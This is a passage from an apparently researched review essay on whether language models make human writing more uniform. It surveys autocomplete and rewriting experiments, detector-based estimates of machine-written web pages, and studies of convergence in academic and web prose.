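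*Artificial Hivemind* (2025) reports a similar effect for open-ended requests from users, with each model repeating itself and different models giving similar answers. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) re-examined its main results in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* and dispute how much they prove. The original study compared answers to one prompt with answers to unrelated prompts, so a shared subject alone would make the answers to one prompt look alike. With a stricter comparison, Schaeffer and colleagues found that some effect remained, but much of the apparent sameness came from answering the same question. They also found that changing the prompt reliably made answers more diverse, and they leave open whether the hivemind is real.

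Their objection also weakens the evidence from the high similarity scores that Fortier and colleagues report for tuned models, because there are no human answers to compare them with. It does not apply to Wenger and Kenett's result, because the people and the models answered the same questions. But Wenger and Kenett's tests measure ideas, so they provide little evidence about sentence structure.

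Models do have recognizable habits of their own. *Beyond "AI Language"* (2026) argues that each has an idiolect, one person's way of using a language, and *AI Brown and AI Koditex* (2025), a companion paper to the Czech and English study, concludes that there is no single "AI language". From plot and structure alone, Russell and colleagues could identify which of the six sources a story came from about 68% of the time. For example, GPT-5.4 used gossip to move the plot in 64% of its stories, and Claude's plots escalated less than any other source's. But the average distance between two models' group centers was 4.3, compared with 6.6 between a model's center and the human one. In fiction, at least, switching models would bring back some variety but leave most of the gap between model and human writing.

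### Results that point the other way

Kendro and colleagues found a richer vocabulary in ChatGPT's essays than in people's, which seems to contradict the premise that machine-written text is less varied. They tested 30 essays each from GPT-3.5, GPT-4, GPT-4.5 and o4-mini, which were released between 2022 and 2025. In an average stretch of 50 words, people used about 38 different words and o4-mini used 45.

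In the same results, the standard deviation of that figure ran from about 1.6 to 2.1 words in the groups of people and from about 0.6 to 0.8 in the groups of ChatGPT essays, so the ChatGPT essays were much closer to one another in how rich their vocabulary was. ChatGPT's essays were longer, which reduces the variation in an average, but GPT-4.5's were only about 30% longer than people's, too little to explain a gap of that size. On this measure, the results support the premise more than they first appear to.

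The sharper challenge concerns text that people write and models edit. *AI Writers Have a Consistent Stylometric Footprint, but AI Editors Do Not* (Shan, Lee and Hao, 2026) compared human texts, texts written entirely by one of eight open models, and human texts edited by one of three open models. It drew on Wikipedia, WikiHow, scientific abstracts, and answers and stories from Reddit. The edited set was made by applying 31 different editing requests to 1,000 originals.

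Across models and sources, text that a model wrote from scratch consistently had a more varied vocabulary than human text and higher entropy, meaning that it used its words more evenly. Text edited by a model had only a slightly more varied vocabulary than the original, and its entropy was slightly lower. The largest change from editing was a fall in the share of content words, such as nouns and verbs, which is surprising because generated text tends to be noun-heavy. Given one edited text and one generated text, a classifier using 14 such features could tell which was which 98% of the time, compared with 80% for an edited text and a human one.

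So evidence about text that a model writes from scratch does not apply to assisted writing, which may account for a large share of use. Editing may still make writers more alike in ways that these features miss. Shan and colleagues compared edited texts with their originals but did not test whether different people's texts became more similar to each other.

Further training can also remove much of the difference. Dawkins, Fraser and Kiritchenko (2025), in *When Detection Fails*, generated tweets on 11 divisive topics with GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini and two small Llama models, and compared them with 11,000 human tweets from before March 2022. They then trained each model further on at most 2,000 ordinary tweets, at a cost of no more than $26 per model. They measured the gap on each feature from −1 to +1, where 0 means that neither group tends to score higher:

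| Feature | Ordinary GPT-4o against people | GPT-4o after training on tweets |
|---|---|---|
| Emojis | 0.92 | 0.05 |
| Length | 0.60 | 0.08 |
| Contractions | 0.39 | −0.02 |
| Adverbs | 0.26 | 0.05 |
| Hashtags | 0.26 | −0.29 |

Nearly every gap closed, although the trained model went from using too many hashtags to using too few. People who tried to tell its tweets from human ones were right 54% of the time, close to chance. The ordinary models also had a lower type-token ratio than people, but their tweets were longer, which could explain the difference.

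The uniform style is therefore a default that developers or users can change, at least for short texts in one register. But these figures measure only how well models match the typical human tweet, which is easier than matching the range of human tweets.

### Newer models

Later models still show the grammatical habits seen in models from 2024. *How Human-Like Are Large Language Models?* (2026) compares several families of open models with people in conversation, creative writing, how-to guides, academic prose and news summaries. All of the models overused present participial clauses and nominalizations in every register, except the Qwen models in creative writing.

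*More Aligned, Less Diverse?* (2026) finds that models from 2025 use less varied sentence structures than models from 2023, despite being larger. The older models wrote more bare noun phrases, such as names and dates. The newer ones used more modifiers and participial phrases and more often joined nouns with "and", which makes the text longer without necessarily adding content. The paper attributes this to newer models avoiding specifics to prevent factual mistakes. Kendro and colleagues found a similar trend in vocabulary, where GPT-4.5 and o4-mini differed more from people than GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 did.

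The trend does not hold on every measure. Shan and colleagues could use their 14 features to distinguish human text from that of Llama, Gemma and Qwen models with 92% to 99% accuracy. In a smaller test, accuracy was about 82% for Gemini 3 Flash and 79% for GPT-5.4-mini. It was also 79% for GPT-oss 120B, the largest open model they tested, but 99% for the smaller model in the same family, so age alone does not explain the difference. Milička and colleagues also found that newer or larger models did not necessarily imitate human style better. The newest models in these comparisons, such as GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, date from early 2026, and their stories were still more alike than people's.

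## What happens to a person's writing when a model helps

People who accept a suggested word or ask a model to tidy a paragraph still do part of the writing. Experiments can test whether this kind of help makes different people's texts more alike, and they show cause and effect more clearly than other evidence on the subject. Researchers either give a model to some people and not to others, or run existing texts through a model and compare the versions. The model's share of the finished text ranges from an occasional word to all of it.

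### Suggestions while typing

Phones were suggesting words long before chatbots. Arnold, Chauncey and Gajos (2020), in *Predictive Text Encourages Predictable Writing*, asked 109 people to each caption twelve photographs on a touchscreen. The keyboard always showed three suggested words for four of the captions, showed them only when the model's confidence in them was high for another four, and showed none for the rest. The suggestions came from a small language model that was trained on other captions and had no access to the photographs.

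Without suggestions, captions averaged 14.6 words, about 6.7 of them unpredictable, meaning that the software would not have offered them before the writer typed the first letter. With suggestions always on, the average fell to 13.9 words, 5.6 of them unpredictable. For example, people might write "man" instead of "hitter" or "baseball player". Arnold and colleagues also suspect that suggestions made people skip words. Someone about to type "green tennis court" might see "tennis" offered, tap it, and leave out "green".

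The suggestions also had benefits. A third of the captions were written without them, but these made up 73 of the 124 captions with typing errors, and most people preferred having the suggestions. Arnold and colleagues don't claim that commercial keyboards have effects of the same size. *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (2023) lists similar findings from other early work, including that people used more standard phrases when writing with a language model.

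Later models could suggest whole sentences. Padmakumar and He (2023), in *Does Writing with Language Models Reduce Content Diversity?*, hired 38 native English speakers with writing or copy-editing experience to write essays of about 300 words on questions such as what is most important for students to learn at school. In each session, a writer wrote one essay alone, one with GPT-3 (a base model) and one with InstructGPT, a related model that OpenAI had tuned on human feedback. Pressing the tab key brought up five continuations, which the writer could accept, edit or ignore. The study produced 300 essays, ten on each topic in each condition.

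Padmakumar and He had another model reduce each essay to its main points, and then scored how much it resembled the others:

homogenization of an essay = sum of its similarities to the other essays on the topic ÷ number of other essays

Each essay's score is its average similarity, measured with Rouge-L, to the other nine essays on the same topic. The average score was 0.154 for people writing alone, 0.158 with GPT-3 and 0.166 with InstructGPT. Only the InstructGPT average was reliably higher than the average for people writing alone, by about 8%. Phrases also recurred more often. For example, "keep up with the news" appeared 6 times in the essays people wrote alone and 14 times in those written with InstructGPT.

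Each model supplied about a third of the characters, so the amount of help cannot explain the difference. But InstructGPT's five suggestions resembled one another more than GPT-3's did, even at a high temperature. This fits the evidence that tuned models produce less varied writing than base models.

The software recorded every keystroke, so Padmakumar and He could separate the writers' words from the model's. The writers' own text repeated phrases no more often than when they worked alone, and the extra similarity came almost entirely from the text InstructGPT contributed. Padmakumar and He find this somewhat reassuring, since it suggests that people do not start writing like the model within a single session. But a keystroke record cannot show a word like "green" that the writer would have typed if no suggestion had appeared.

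### Indian and American writers

All of Padmakumar and He's writers were native English speakers, so the experiment could not show whether people from one culture drift towards the style of another. *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances* (Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha, 2024), a Cornell study, tested this with 60 people who had always lived in India and 58 who had always lived in the United States. Each person wrote four pieces in English of at least 50 words: one about a favorite food, one about a favorite public figure, one about a favorite festival or holiday, and an email asking a boss for two weeks' leave.

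The researchers assigned people at random to write alone (24 Indians and 29 Americans) or with autocomplete (36 Indians and 29 Americans). With autocomplete, GPT-4o suggested up to ten words in grey whenever the writer paused, and the writer could press tab to accept them. Its instructions did not mention any country. In a trial run, adding "Give American suggestions" changed little, because the model already defaulted to Western suggestions. It switched to Indian ones once the writer's text gave it an Indian context.

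Autocomplete always suggested pizza or sushi first when Indian writers were naming a food, and Christmas first when they were naming a festival. Most people kept typing until a suitable suggestion appeared. Three of the 36 Indians with autocomplete chose sushi as their favorite food, and none of the 24 without it did, but these numbers are too small to prove much.

Agarwal and colleagues then measured how alike the essays were by comparing their embeddings, lists of numbers that a language model assigns to texts so that similar texts get similar lists. The average cosine similarity between an Indian's essay and an American's on the same topic was 0.48 when neither had autocomplete and 0.54 when both did. Essays also became more alike within each country, by similar amounts.

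Cosine similarity is the same in both directions, so these figures do not show who moved towards whom. The researchers also compared groups in which only one side had help. With autocomplete, Indians wrote more like unaided Americans by 0.22 standard deviations, and Americans wrote more like unaided Indians by 0.12. This is consistent with GPT-4o pulling everyone towards a default closer to American writing. Both effects are small, and the statistical tests make them look more certain than they are. The main comparison, for example, treats 6,960 pairs of essays as separate observations, although only 118 people wrote them.

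A second test measured how accurately a simple classifier could tell which country a writer came from. Its accuracy fell from 90.6% on unaided essays to 83.5% on assisted ones. On emails alone, it fell from 82.9% to 60%, where always guessing the larger group would have scored about 55%. The email sample was small, with 53 unaided and 65 assisted. But people requesting leave have no reason to name a favorite dish or festival, so the emails are the best evidence that autocomplete changed how people wrote as well as what they wrote about.

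Correcting mistakes does not seem to be the main reason. Errors flagged by a grammar checker fell by similar amounts in both countries, and the fall was statistically significant only among the Americans. Unaided Indians had a lower type-token ratio (a measure of vocabulary variety) than unaided Americans. With autocomplete, the average Indian essay became more varied and the gap almost disappeared.

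The researchers also read the Indian essays. One person, writing alone about biryani, described cooking it in the Malabar style with nutmeg and serving it with raita, lemon pickle and date chutney. Another, writing with autocomplete, praised its "rich flavors and spices". Assisted essays about Diwali similarly left out the worship of the goddess Laxmi and included phrases like "joyous celebrations", although the one printed in the paper still mentions lamps, fireworks and painting the house. Different people wrote the assisted and unassisted essays, so some of the contrast may come from the writers' own interests, such as how keen they were on cooking.

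Autocomplete supplied 53% of the average Indian essay and 42% of the average American one. It saved both groups about a third of their time, but each accepted suggestion sped up the Indian writers less. Indians who do paid tasks on an international website probably know more about American culture than most Indians do, so the effect could be larger among other Indians. Unlike chatbot users, people using built-in autocomplete cannot ask for a different style.

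### Rewriting a finished draft

In a paper that *Nature Human Behaviour* published in August 2026, Sourati and colleagues tested what happens when a model rewrites a whole draft. They took 1,000 Reddit stories and 1,000 computer science abstracts from before ChatGPT's release and had GPT-3.5, Llama 3 70B and Gemini Pro rewrite them. They used twelve requests that people might type, such as to rephrase the text, make it more concise or make it more formal. They also tracked published text over time, where causes are much harder to establish.

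The request can change a text a great deal. In one story the narrator is strapped to a chair and can still twist from side to side. Asked for an academic style, GPT-3.5 wrote that "limited torsional mobility of the torso remained". But if many people make the same request, their texts can still converge. The variance of the texts' complexity scores changed as follows for two of the requests:

| Model and request | Abstracts (originals: 0.0090) | Reddit stories (originals: 0.0091) |
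|---|---|---|
| Gemini Pro, rephrase | 0.0071 | 0.0076 |
| Gemini Pro, grammar | 0.0074 | 0.0069 |
| GPT-3.5, rephrase | 0.0070 | 0.0063 |
| GPT-3.5, grammar | 0.0071 | 0.0068 |
| Llama 3, rephrase | 0.0064 | 0.0045 |
| Llama 3, grammar | 0.0111 | 0.0069 |

The variance fell in eleven of the twelve cases, by between 16% and 51%. The paper's headline range, repeated in Nature Asia's press release *Artificial intelligence* (2026), is 21% to 50%. The smallest fall was for Reddit stories rephrased by Gemini, and could be due to chance. The largest was for Reddit stories rephrased by Llama 3.

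The exception is the set of abstracts that Llama 3 rewrote for grammar, where the variance rose by 23%. This rise is statistically significant on one of the paper's two tests and falls just short on the other. Either way, rewriting doesn't always make texts more alike, and the outcome depends on the model, the request and the type of text.

The "grammar" request was also broader than its name suggests. It told the model to use the best syntax and grammar and to make "other revisions that are necessary", so the results don't show what happens when a writer asks only for corrections, as the man with the soda bread might have done.

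### What a rewrite hides about the writer

Sourati and colleagues also found that rewriting made it harder for classifiers to predict writers' traits, most of all their age. The classifiers predicted age, gender and party from the speeches from the US Congress, personality from undergraduates' essays, empathy from essays about news stories, and moral values from Facebook posts. Their F1 scores fell by about six points on average. They lost 42% of their advantage over guessing for party, and between 39% and 52% for personality, empathy and moral values.

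When a rewrite changed the classifier's answer, it was more often to "older" than "younger", "male" than "female", and "Democrat" than "Republican". The shift was large for age and party but small for gender. Rewritten texts also appeared to come from people with stronger moral concerns, less empathy and less extraversion. Sourati and colleagues conclude that rewriting both blurs the differences between writers and pushes them towards an older, male, politically liberal profile.

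The evidence for age, gender and party in that profile comes entirely from politicians' speeches, some of them from the nineteenth century, so the study doesn't show that a chatbot has the same effect on everyday writing, such as a teenager's email. "Older" means that a speech resembled those of older members of Congress. The classifiers were trained only on the original speeches and had to assign unfamiliar, machine-polished prose to one of their existing groups, so they may have labelled it older and male just because it was formal.

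To find out which clues disappeared, the researchers checked links that psychologists already knew about between kinds of words and traits. Some links held after rewriting. For example, people high in neuroticism used more negative-emotion words both before (a correlation of 0.190) and after (0.199). Other links weakened. Women used more negative-emotion words than men by a quarter of a standard deviation in the original speeches, but by less than a tenth after rewriting.

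Some of the reported losses are slight. Sourati and colleagues count a link as lost when it is no longer statistically significant, and a weak link can lose significance with very little change. For example, the correlation between extraversion and pronoun use, already almost too weak to be useful, fell from 0.064 to 0.055.

Sourati and colleagues acknowledge that losing such clues can also protect the writer from surveillance and discrimination. But the classifiers still did better than chance on every trait, so relying on a rewrite for anonymity would be risky.

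### Whether the meaning survives

Sourati and colleagues conclude that a text's core meaning survives when a model rewrites it, which matters to people deciding whether to accept a polished draft. They base this mainly on similarity to the original, which scored above 0.95 for most rewrites. As a check, four of the researchers also rated 20 pairs of Reddit texts for similarity of meaning, giving them an average of 2.97 out of 3.

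*How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* reaches the opposite conclusion. The researchers used essays about self-driving cars that 86 university students had written in 2021. Each student had revised a first draft after receiving an expert's comments. The researchers gave the same drafts and comments to GPT-5-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku, with one of five instructions ranging from a general revision to correcting grammar only, so they could compare each model's revision with the student's own.

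The students made small changes that took their essays in different directions, but the models made larger changes, mostly in the same direction, even when told to make minimal edits. Under that instruction, the models cut pronouns by 31% to 56% and added 40% to 87% more adjectives, while the students rarely changed the share of any word class by more than 5%.

One student argued that America might not be ready for self-driving cars, "since the perks do not outweigh the persistent cons". Claude Haiku, asked only to fix the grammar, changed this to "since the drawbacks do not outweigh the benefits". The edit reversed the student's reason but kept the conclusion, so the sentence no longer makes sense. It also removed the student's "perhaps".

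The two papers measure different things, which explains much of the disagreement. Both turn texts into embeddings, but Sourati and colleagues measure how close a rewrite is to its original, while *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* compares the size and direction of the models' changes with those of human changes. Suppose an embedding had only two numbers. A draft is at (10, 1), the student's revision at (10, 1.3) and the model's at (10, 3). The cosine similarity between the draft and the model's version is 0.98, which looks like near-perfect preservation, but the model moved the text almost seven times as far as the student did.

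The second paper also plots the essays on a two-dimensional map, using the directions in which the texts differ most. The map leaves out whatever all the essays share, which makes small differences easy to see. Neither measure cleanly separates meaning from wording, so part of the shift that the paper calls semantic could be a change in register.

The kinds of text also differ. A story about a captive can keep its meaning through many changes of wording, but swapping two words can reverse an argument. Some of the experts' comments dealt with claims and evidence, which might have encouraged a model to do more than correct the grammar. The comments can't be the whole explanation, because the models tended to make larger changes without them. For essays that take a position, examples like the reversed argument are better evidence than a high similarity score, and they suggest that a writer should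 reread even a light edit.

The shared direction of the edits doesn't prove that the essays became more alike, because essays that all moved the same distance in the same direction would be as far apart as before. But the models did replace more of each writer's vocabulary than the students' own revisions did. On a scale where 0 means identical word frequencies, the students' revisions mostly scored between 0.2 and 0.3, while Claude Haiku's edits, the lightest of the three models', averaged 0.476.

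### How much help people take

The same paper includes a trial in which 100 American native speakers of English wrote an essay on whether money leads to happiness. The researchers gave 55 access to GPT-4o mini, to use however they liked, and gave the other 45 no model. About half of these 55 used it lightly, for information or advice, or refused to let it write for them. The rest had it write much of the essay.

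The heavy users' essays clustered together on a map of embeddings, apart from the essays by light users and people without a model, which were mixed together. The map uses t-SNE, which doesn't preserve distances well, so the tightness of the cluster is weak evidence. The heavy users' essays also used half as many pronouns, and the share that took neither side of the question was 69% higher.

This suggests that asking a chatbot for advice changes a person's style much less than asking it for text. But the researchers randomized only access to the model, and participants chose how much to use it. People with strong opinions or a distinctive style may have preferred to write for themselves, in which case their essays would have stood out anyway.

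Compared with people who wrote without a model, heavy users described their essays as less creative and much less in their own voice, but they were just as satisfied with the result. These writers have little reason to change, a problem that Thejaswi and colleagues predicted would arise when a distinctive style mostly benefits other people.

Paid participants may not care much about an essay on happiness, so the researchers also looked at peer reviews for a 2026 machine learning conference. Reviewers had reason to be careful, because the conference banned AI-written reviews and senior colleagues could see their names. The researchers chose about 9,000 papers that each had one review a detector classed as human-written and one it classed as machine-written. The machine-written reviews gave slightly higher scores, 4.43 on average compared with 4.13, and commented on reproducibility more than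 twice as often. The human reviewers were 58% more likely to criticize a paper for being unclear. Reviewers who have a model write their reviews may differ from their colleagues in other ways, so some of these differences could come from the reviewers rather than the model.

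## Whether published writing has become more alike

Experiments show that a model can make people's writing more alike on a single task. Published writing as a whole will show the same change only if enough of it passes through models and the effect is large enough to stand out from other changes in how people write. To estimate how much text is machine-written, researchers use AI detectors, programs that classify a text as human or machine-written from its wording. These programs misclassify some texts of both kinds.

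### How much of the web is machine-written

In *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?*, a Pew Research Center study, Bestvater, Smith and colleagues (2026) sampled 10,000 English-language web pages at random from each of the 49 snapshots that Common Crawl took between January 2021 and July 2026. Open Pangram, a detector that anyone can download, scored each page from 0 (fully human) to 1 (fully machine-written). In the July 2026 sample, 10% of pages scored 0.2 or more, the cutoff the researchers used.

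Much of the web is older than ChatGPT, so this figure understates how much new writing comes from models. Among pages with a publication date after ChatGPT's release, the share was 35%. But only 10% to 15% of the pages in a snapshot carry a date, and they aren't a random selection, so the 35% share may not hold for new pages in general.

Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, used the same archive and reached a much higher estimate. They analyzed 5.1 million pages in all languages, from 71 snapshots between January 2019 and August 2026, and estimated that a model had written or edited text on about 24% of pages in August 2026. That share grew by 4.6 percentage points a year between early 2023 and early 2025, and by 8.1 points a year since then.

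The two final snapshots are only a month apart, so timing cannot explain the difference between 10% and 24%. The gap is wider for English pages, the only ones Pew covered. Visokay and colleagues estimate that the machine-written share is 32.8% for pages entirely in English, about three times Pew's estimate, and 17.0% for pages with no English.

Part of the gap may come from which pages each study counted. Visokay and colleagues dropped pages with fewer than 500 characters of main text, such as login pages, which removed 42% of everything Common Crawl captured over the period. Pew doesn't mention a minimum length in its description of its method. If none of the dropped pages contained machine-written text, 32.8% of the longer pages would be roughly 19% of all English pages, still almost double Pew's figure.

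The studies also treat detector errors differently. Pew reports the share of pages that the detector flagged. Visokay and colleagues estimate how often their detectors miss machine-written text and how often they flag human text, and adjust for both. If p is the true share of machine-written pages, s the share of them that the detector catches, and f the share of human pages that it wrongly flags, then:

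share flagged = s × p + f × (1 − p)

p = (share flagged − f) ÷ (s − f)

Suppose a detector flags 10% of pages, catches 60% of the machine-written ones and wrongly flags 1% of the human ones. The true share of machine-written pages is then (10% − 1%) ÷ (60% − 1%), or about 15%. The actual model uses separate error rates for different languages, kinds of site and text lengths. The adjustment can also lower an estimate, because some flags are false. Open Pangram flagged about 1% of Pew's pages from 2021 and 2022, when there was almost no machine-written text.

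It is unclear how much each difference contributes, so a tenth to a third is a fair range for the share of English pages containing machine-written text in mid-2026. In these studies, the share is rising and depends heavily on the kind of site. Visokay and colleagues estimate 29.5% for .com pages and about 6% for .edu and .gov pages. They also ranked sites by how many other well-linked sites link to them. In the least-linked group, 27.5% of pages contained machine-written text, compared with 11.6% in the most-linked group, which includes Wikimedia and the Internet Archive.

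The two least-linked groups, which consist of small businesses, local organizations and personal sites, account for about four-fifths of the growth since the end of 2021. Such sites rarely have an editor or a house style, so their writing may have had more variety to lose than a government department's. But people probably spend more of their reading time on well-linked sites, so machine-written text is likely to make up a smaller share of what they read than of all pages.

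Figures for other kinds of publishing are lower, but also older. Visokay and colleagues cite an audit of 186,000 American newspaper articles from summer 2025, which found signs of AI use in about 9%, mostly at small local outlets. *How Did Writing Change At CHI?* cites an estimate that models had modified up to 22% of computer science papers by late 2024.

These totals are more reliable than the detector's verdict on any single page. Pew ran 62,370 of its pages through a commercial version of the same detector, and the two versions agreed on 96% of them. But both versions classified most pages as human, so they would have agreed on about 90% by chance. Visokay and colleagues describe what can happen when people rely on a single verdict. In October 2026 the organizers of the Caine Prize for African Writing put the winning story under review after a journalist reported that a detector had flagged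 nearly all of it as AI-written. The author denies using AI.

### Whether new web pages resemble one another

The premise that enough writing passes through models to matter therefore looks sound for the web. In *The Impact of AI-Generated Text on the Internet*, Dolezal, Alam and colleagues (2026) tested whether web pages have grown more alike as a result. They took monthly samples from the Internet Archive, a nonprofit library of old web pages, between August 2022 and May 2025. They analyzed the longest paragraph in each page's earliest saved copy, keeping only English paragraphs of at least 100 words. By mid-2025, their detector classed about 35% of newly published websites as AI-generated or AI-assisted.

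The researchers then tested whether pages resembled one another more in months with more machine-written text. The pages were more similar in meaning in those months, with a correlation of 0.47 that is unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.004), and the machine-written pages were a third more similar to one another than the human-written ones. The correlation for style was 0.24, which could easily be due to chance (p = 0.17). In a survey for the same study, 83% of American adults agreed that individual writing styles are disappearing in favor of a uniform voice, and 61% agreed that the range of ideas is shrinking.

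The result on style is weak evidence that styles have stayed varied. With only 33 monthly samples, a correlation of 0.24 is compatible with a true value from about −0.1 to 0.5. Machine-written pages could also be noticeably alike without raising the average similarity much, because in a month when 35% of sites are machine-written, only 12% of random pairs (0.35 × 0.35) consist of two machine-written sites.

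There is also some doubt about what the style measure captures. The paper's results describe it as embeddings of writing style, but its methods section describes a comparison of three-character sequences:

similarity = sequences found in both texts ÷ sequences found in either text

"The cat" contains five three-character sequences, counting the space as a character, and so does "the car". Four of the six different sequences appear in both phrases, so the pair scores 0.67. A measure like this responds mainly to shared words and spellings. Two writers who build every sentence the same way would still score low if one wrote about cats and the other about tax.

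The finding on meaning also has a weakness, because the share of machine-written text rose through most of the three years and would therefore correlate with anything else that drifted over that time, such as what people make websites about. The direct comparison of machine-written and human pages avoids this problem and supports the view that machine-written pages cover a narrower range of content.

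### Stories, local news and abstracts

Sourati and colleagues looked for signs that writing style had narrowed in three large collections of texts from before and after ChatGPT's release. The collections contain 318,490 stories that Reddit users wrote in response to prompts, 379,583 articles from Patch, a network of American local news sites, and 80,238 computer science abstracts from arXiv, where researchers post papers. The Patch articles end in November 2023, and the other two collections end a year later. For each month, the researchers calculated how much the texts varied in complexity, using the variance of a composite measure of vocabulary and sentence structure. They used the same measure in their rewriting experiment.

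They then fitted a line with a possible break at ChatGPT's launch:

variance in a month = a + b₁ × time + b₂ × onset + b₃ × time since launch

Onset is 0 before the launch and 1 after it, and time since launch is 0 until the launch and then counts up. b₁ is the trend before the launch, b₂ is any sudden change at the launch, and b₃ is the change in the trend afterwards. If models gradually made writing more alike, b₃ should be negative.

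| Collection | Trend before the launch | Sudden change at the launch | Change in trend afterwards | Does the share of AI text help predict the variance? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| arXiv abstracts | Falling | None detectable | Steeper fall | Yes (p = 0.036) |
| Reddit stories | No clear trend | None detectable | Turns to a fall | Yes (p = 0.002) |
| Patch articles | Rising slightly | Large drop | Turns to a fall (p = 0.049) | No (p = 0.114) |

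The change in trend is negative in all three collections, as expected if the argument is correct. On arXiv the variance was already falling, and after the launch it fell almost three times as fast. This is the best evidence so far that published writing has become more alike as chatbot use has grown.

Sourati and colleagues also describe an immediate shock at ChatGPT's launch, but a sudden drop appears only at Patch, and it is hard to explain. ChatGPT came out on the last day of November 2022, so local reporters would have needed to adopt it almost at once to cause the drop. Sourati and colleagues suggest that reporters who don't use models may still imitate machine-written prose, but imitation should take longer than a month. A change in Patch's contributors or editing software could also produce a sudden drop.

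The last column of the table comes from a Granger causality test, which measures whether one series of numbers helps to predict another. The researchers forecast the variance from its own past values, then again with the past share of AI-written texts added. If the second forecast is better by more than chance would explain, the share of AI text is said to "Granger-cause" the variance. This does not establish that AI text changes the variance, because a third factor could drive both.

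On arXiv the forecast used the previous five months, which is plausible. On Reddit a standard statistical rule selected 20 months, so the test had to estimate 41 coefficients from 62 months of data. The Reddit data also end only two years after ChatGPT's launch, so for all but the last four months, a 20-month window includes months when there was almost no AI text. Sourati and colleagues suggest that the delay is long because Reddit's users may have adopted chatbots more slowly. But slower adoption would postpone the rise in AI text itself, and the test measures the delay between that rise and the fall in variance.

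The same 20-month window and a shorter collection left the Patch test with so little data that it could easily have missed a real link. Its failure to find one is therefore only weak evidence for or against a link.

Another problem is that the researchers' model allowed the trend to change only at ChatGPT's launch. If the variance of computer science abstracts had started to fall faster in 2021, for example, the model would still show a change at the end of 2022.

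### Changes that began before chatbots

*How Did Writing Change At CHI?* covers the full text of 14,262 papers, or 115.5 million words, from every year of a human-computer interaction conference between 1982 and 2026. Over the last decade, the prose became denser. Words grew longer, and scores on the Flesch scale, which fall as words and sentences lengthen, entered the "very difficult" band in 2022. The researchers estimated that the change began in the early 2020s, at or before the first papers whose authors could have used ChatGPT.

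Vocabulary grew more varied over the same period, on measures that correct for length, and sentence rhythm did not become more uniform. Writers can use a more varied vocabulary and still grow more alike in other ways. Johnson, Duckworth and Green report that the wording of 372,793 college applicants' personal statements became more varied after ChatGPT's release, while the ideas became less varied.

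Shared phrasing, the number of four-word sequences that recur across different papers, is a more direct test. At CHI it began to rise in 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT's release, and by 2026 it was back to its historical level. The early start counts against models as the main cause, and so does the later fall, since more authors were presumably using models in 2026 than in any earlier year. Other possible causes are the conference's switch from a page limit to a word limit in 2021 and papers about the pandemic, which had stock phrases of its own.

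The researchers also counted function words, such as "the", "of" and "but", which writers need whatever their subject. A program could identify recent papers from these words alone, so style had changed as well as topics. But the overall profile of function words barely changed.

This is good evidence that no large convergence took place at CHI, but weaker evidence against a small one, since the shared-phrasing measure uses only 25 papers a year. This finding and that of Sourati and colleagues could both be right, because the CHI study covers whole papers and theirs used abstracts. Abstracts are short and heavily edited, and authors may be more willing to use a chatbot for them than for a full paper.

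The evidence on first languages also points to an early start. *Can We Still Trace L1 Signals?* tested how well a program could guess authors' native languages from the abstracts of computational linguistics papers. It compared papers published up to 2015, from 2016 to 2022, and from 2023 to 2025. The middle period begins in the year Google released its neural machine translation system. Each period had 50 abstracts from each of eight groups of authors: American, British, French, German, Italian, Chinese, Japanese and Korean. Some abstracts were duplicated where there were too few papers. The researchers inferred authors' backgrounds from their names and institutions, so some labels are probably wrong.

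They trained two language models for the task on abstracts from 1999 to 2021. Random guessing would score 12.5%. The model based on Qwen3 was right for 72.8% of the oldest abstracts and 63.3% of the newest, and the one based on Gemma 3 fell from 71.8% to 59.0%. For both models, most of the decline came between the first two periods, and the decline after 2022 was small enough to be due to chance.

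However, a sample of 400 abstracts per period could miss a further fall of five or six points. The researchers' own counts of grammatical features suggest that some narrowing continued. Before 2016, Japanese, Chinese and Korean authors used "a" and "the" less often than European authors did. After 2022, the Europeans' use of articles dropped sharply towards the East Asian level. Both groups seem to be settling on the same compressed, noun-heavy style rather than learning American English.

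The effect also varied by group. Guesses about Japanese, Korean and British authors became much less accurate, while those about Chinese and French authors did not follow the general decline. Tools correcting learners' errors would not explain the British decline, because British authors make no such errors. The Gemma program's F1 score for British authors fell from 0.565 to 0.235, and it labelled most of the British papers it got wrong as American.

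The study suggests that translation software was already making scientific English less varied before chatbots. This is uncertain, because computational linguistics changed enormously around 2016 and its abstracts changed with it. In a separate experiment, the researchers had recent language models rewrite the abstracts, which hid the writers' first languages more than the changes over time had. Actual use of these models from 2023 to 2025 therefore seems to have been too light or too partial to have the full effect, though heavier use could still produce it.

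### Researchers who use models and researchers who don't

If models cause convergence, it should be concentrated among the people who use them. *Divergent LLM Adoption and Heterogeneous Convergence Paths in Research Writing* (2025) compares how much the writing of researchers who adopted GPT and those who did not changed after ChatGPT's release. This comparison cancels out trends that affect everyone, such as a fashion for shorter sentences. Both junior and senior adopters moved markedly towards GPT's style, while non-adopters' writing stayed more stable.

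*Does Scientific Writing Converge to U.S. English?* (2025) compares AI-assisted and unassisted papers from outside the United States, within the same journal and year. Relative to 2022, the assisted papers became more similar to American scientific writing, by 0.15% in 2023 and 0.4% in 2024. There was no such trend before ChatGPT, and the effect appeared across scientific fields.

Both shifts are tiny, though the second is more than twice the first. They also depend on how researchers decide which papers were written with a model's help. If researchers classify papers by style, some of the measured shift towards a model's style is a result of the classification.

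Part of this convergence may come from less fluent writers of English catching up. *Can We Still Trace L1 Signals?* cites a study that found higher rates of model-assisted writing among non-native English speakers than among native speakers. If writers who started behind gain the most, the gap between writers narrows even though nobody's prose gets worse. Authors whose papers had suffered for their English would probably not call that a loss, but it still reduces the differences between writers and removes some first-language traces along with the mistakes.

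### What marker words show

The best-known evidence about machine-written prose concerns marker words, such as "delve", that models overuse. Kousha and Thelwall (2025) tracked twelve of them in six databases of academic papers. Between 2022 and 2024, "delve" became sixteen times as common, "underscore" eleven times and "intricate" eight times. Growth was much greater in science and engineering than in the social sciences and humanities.

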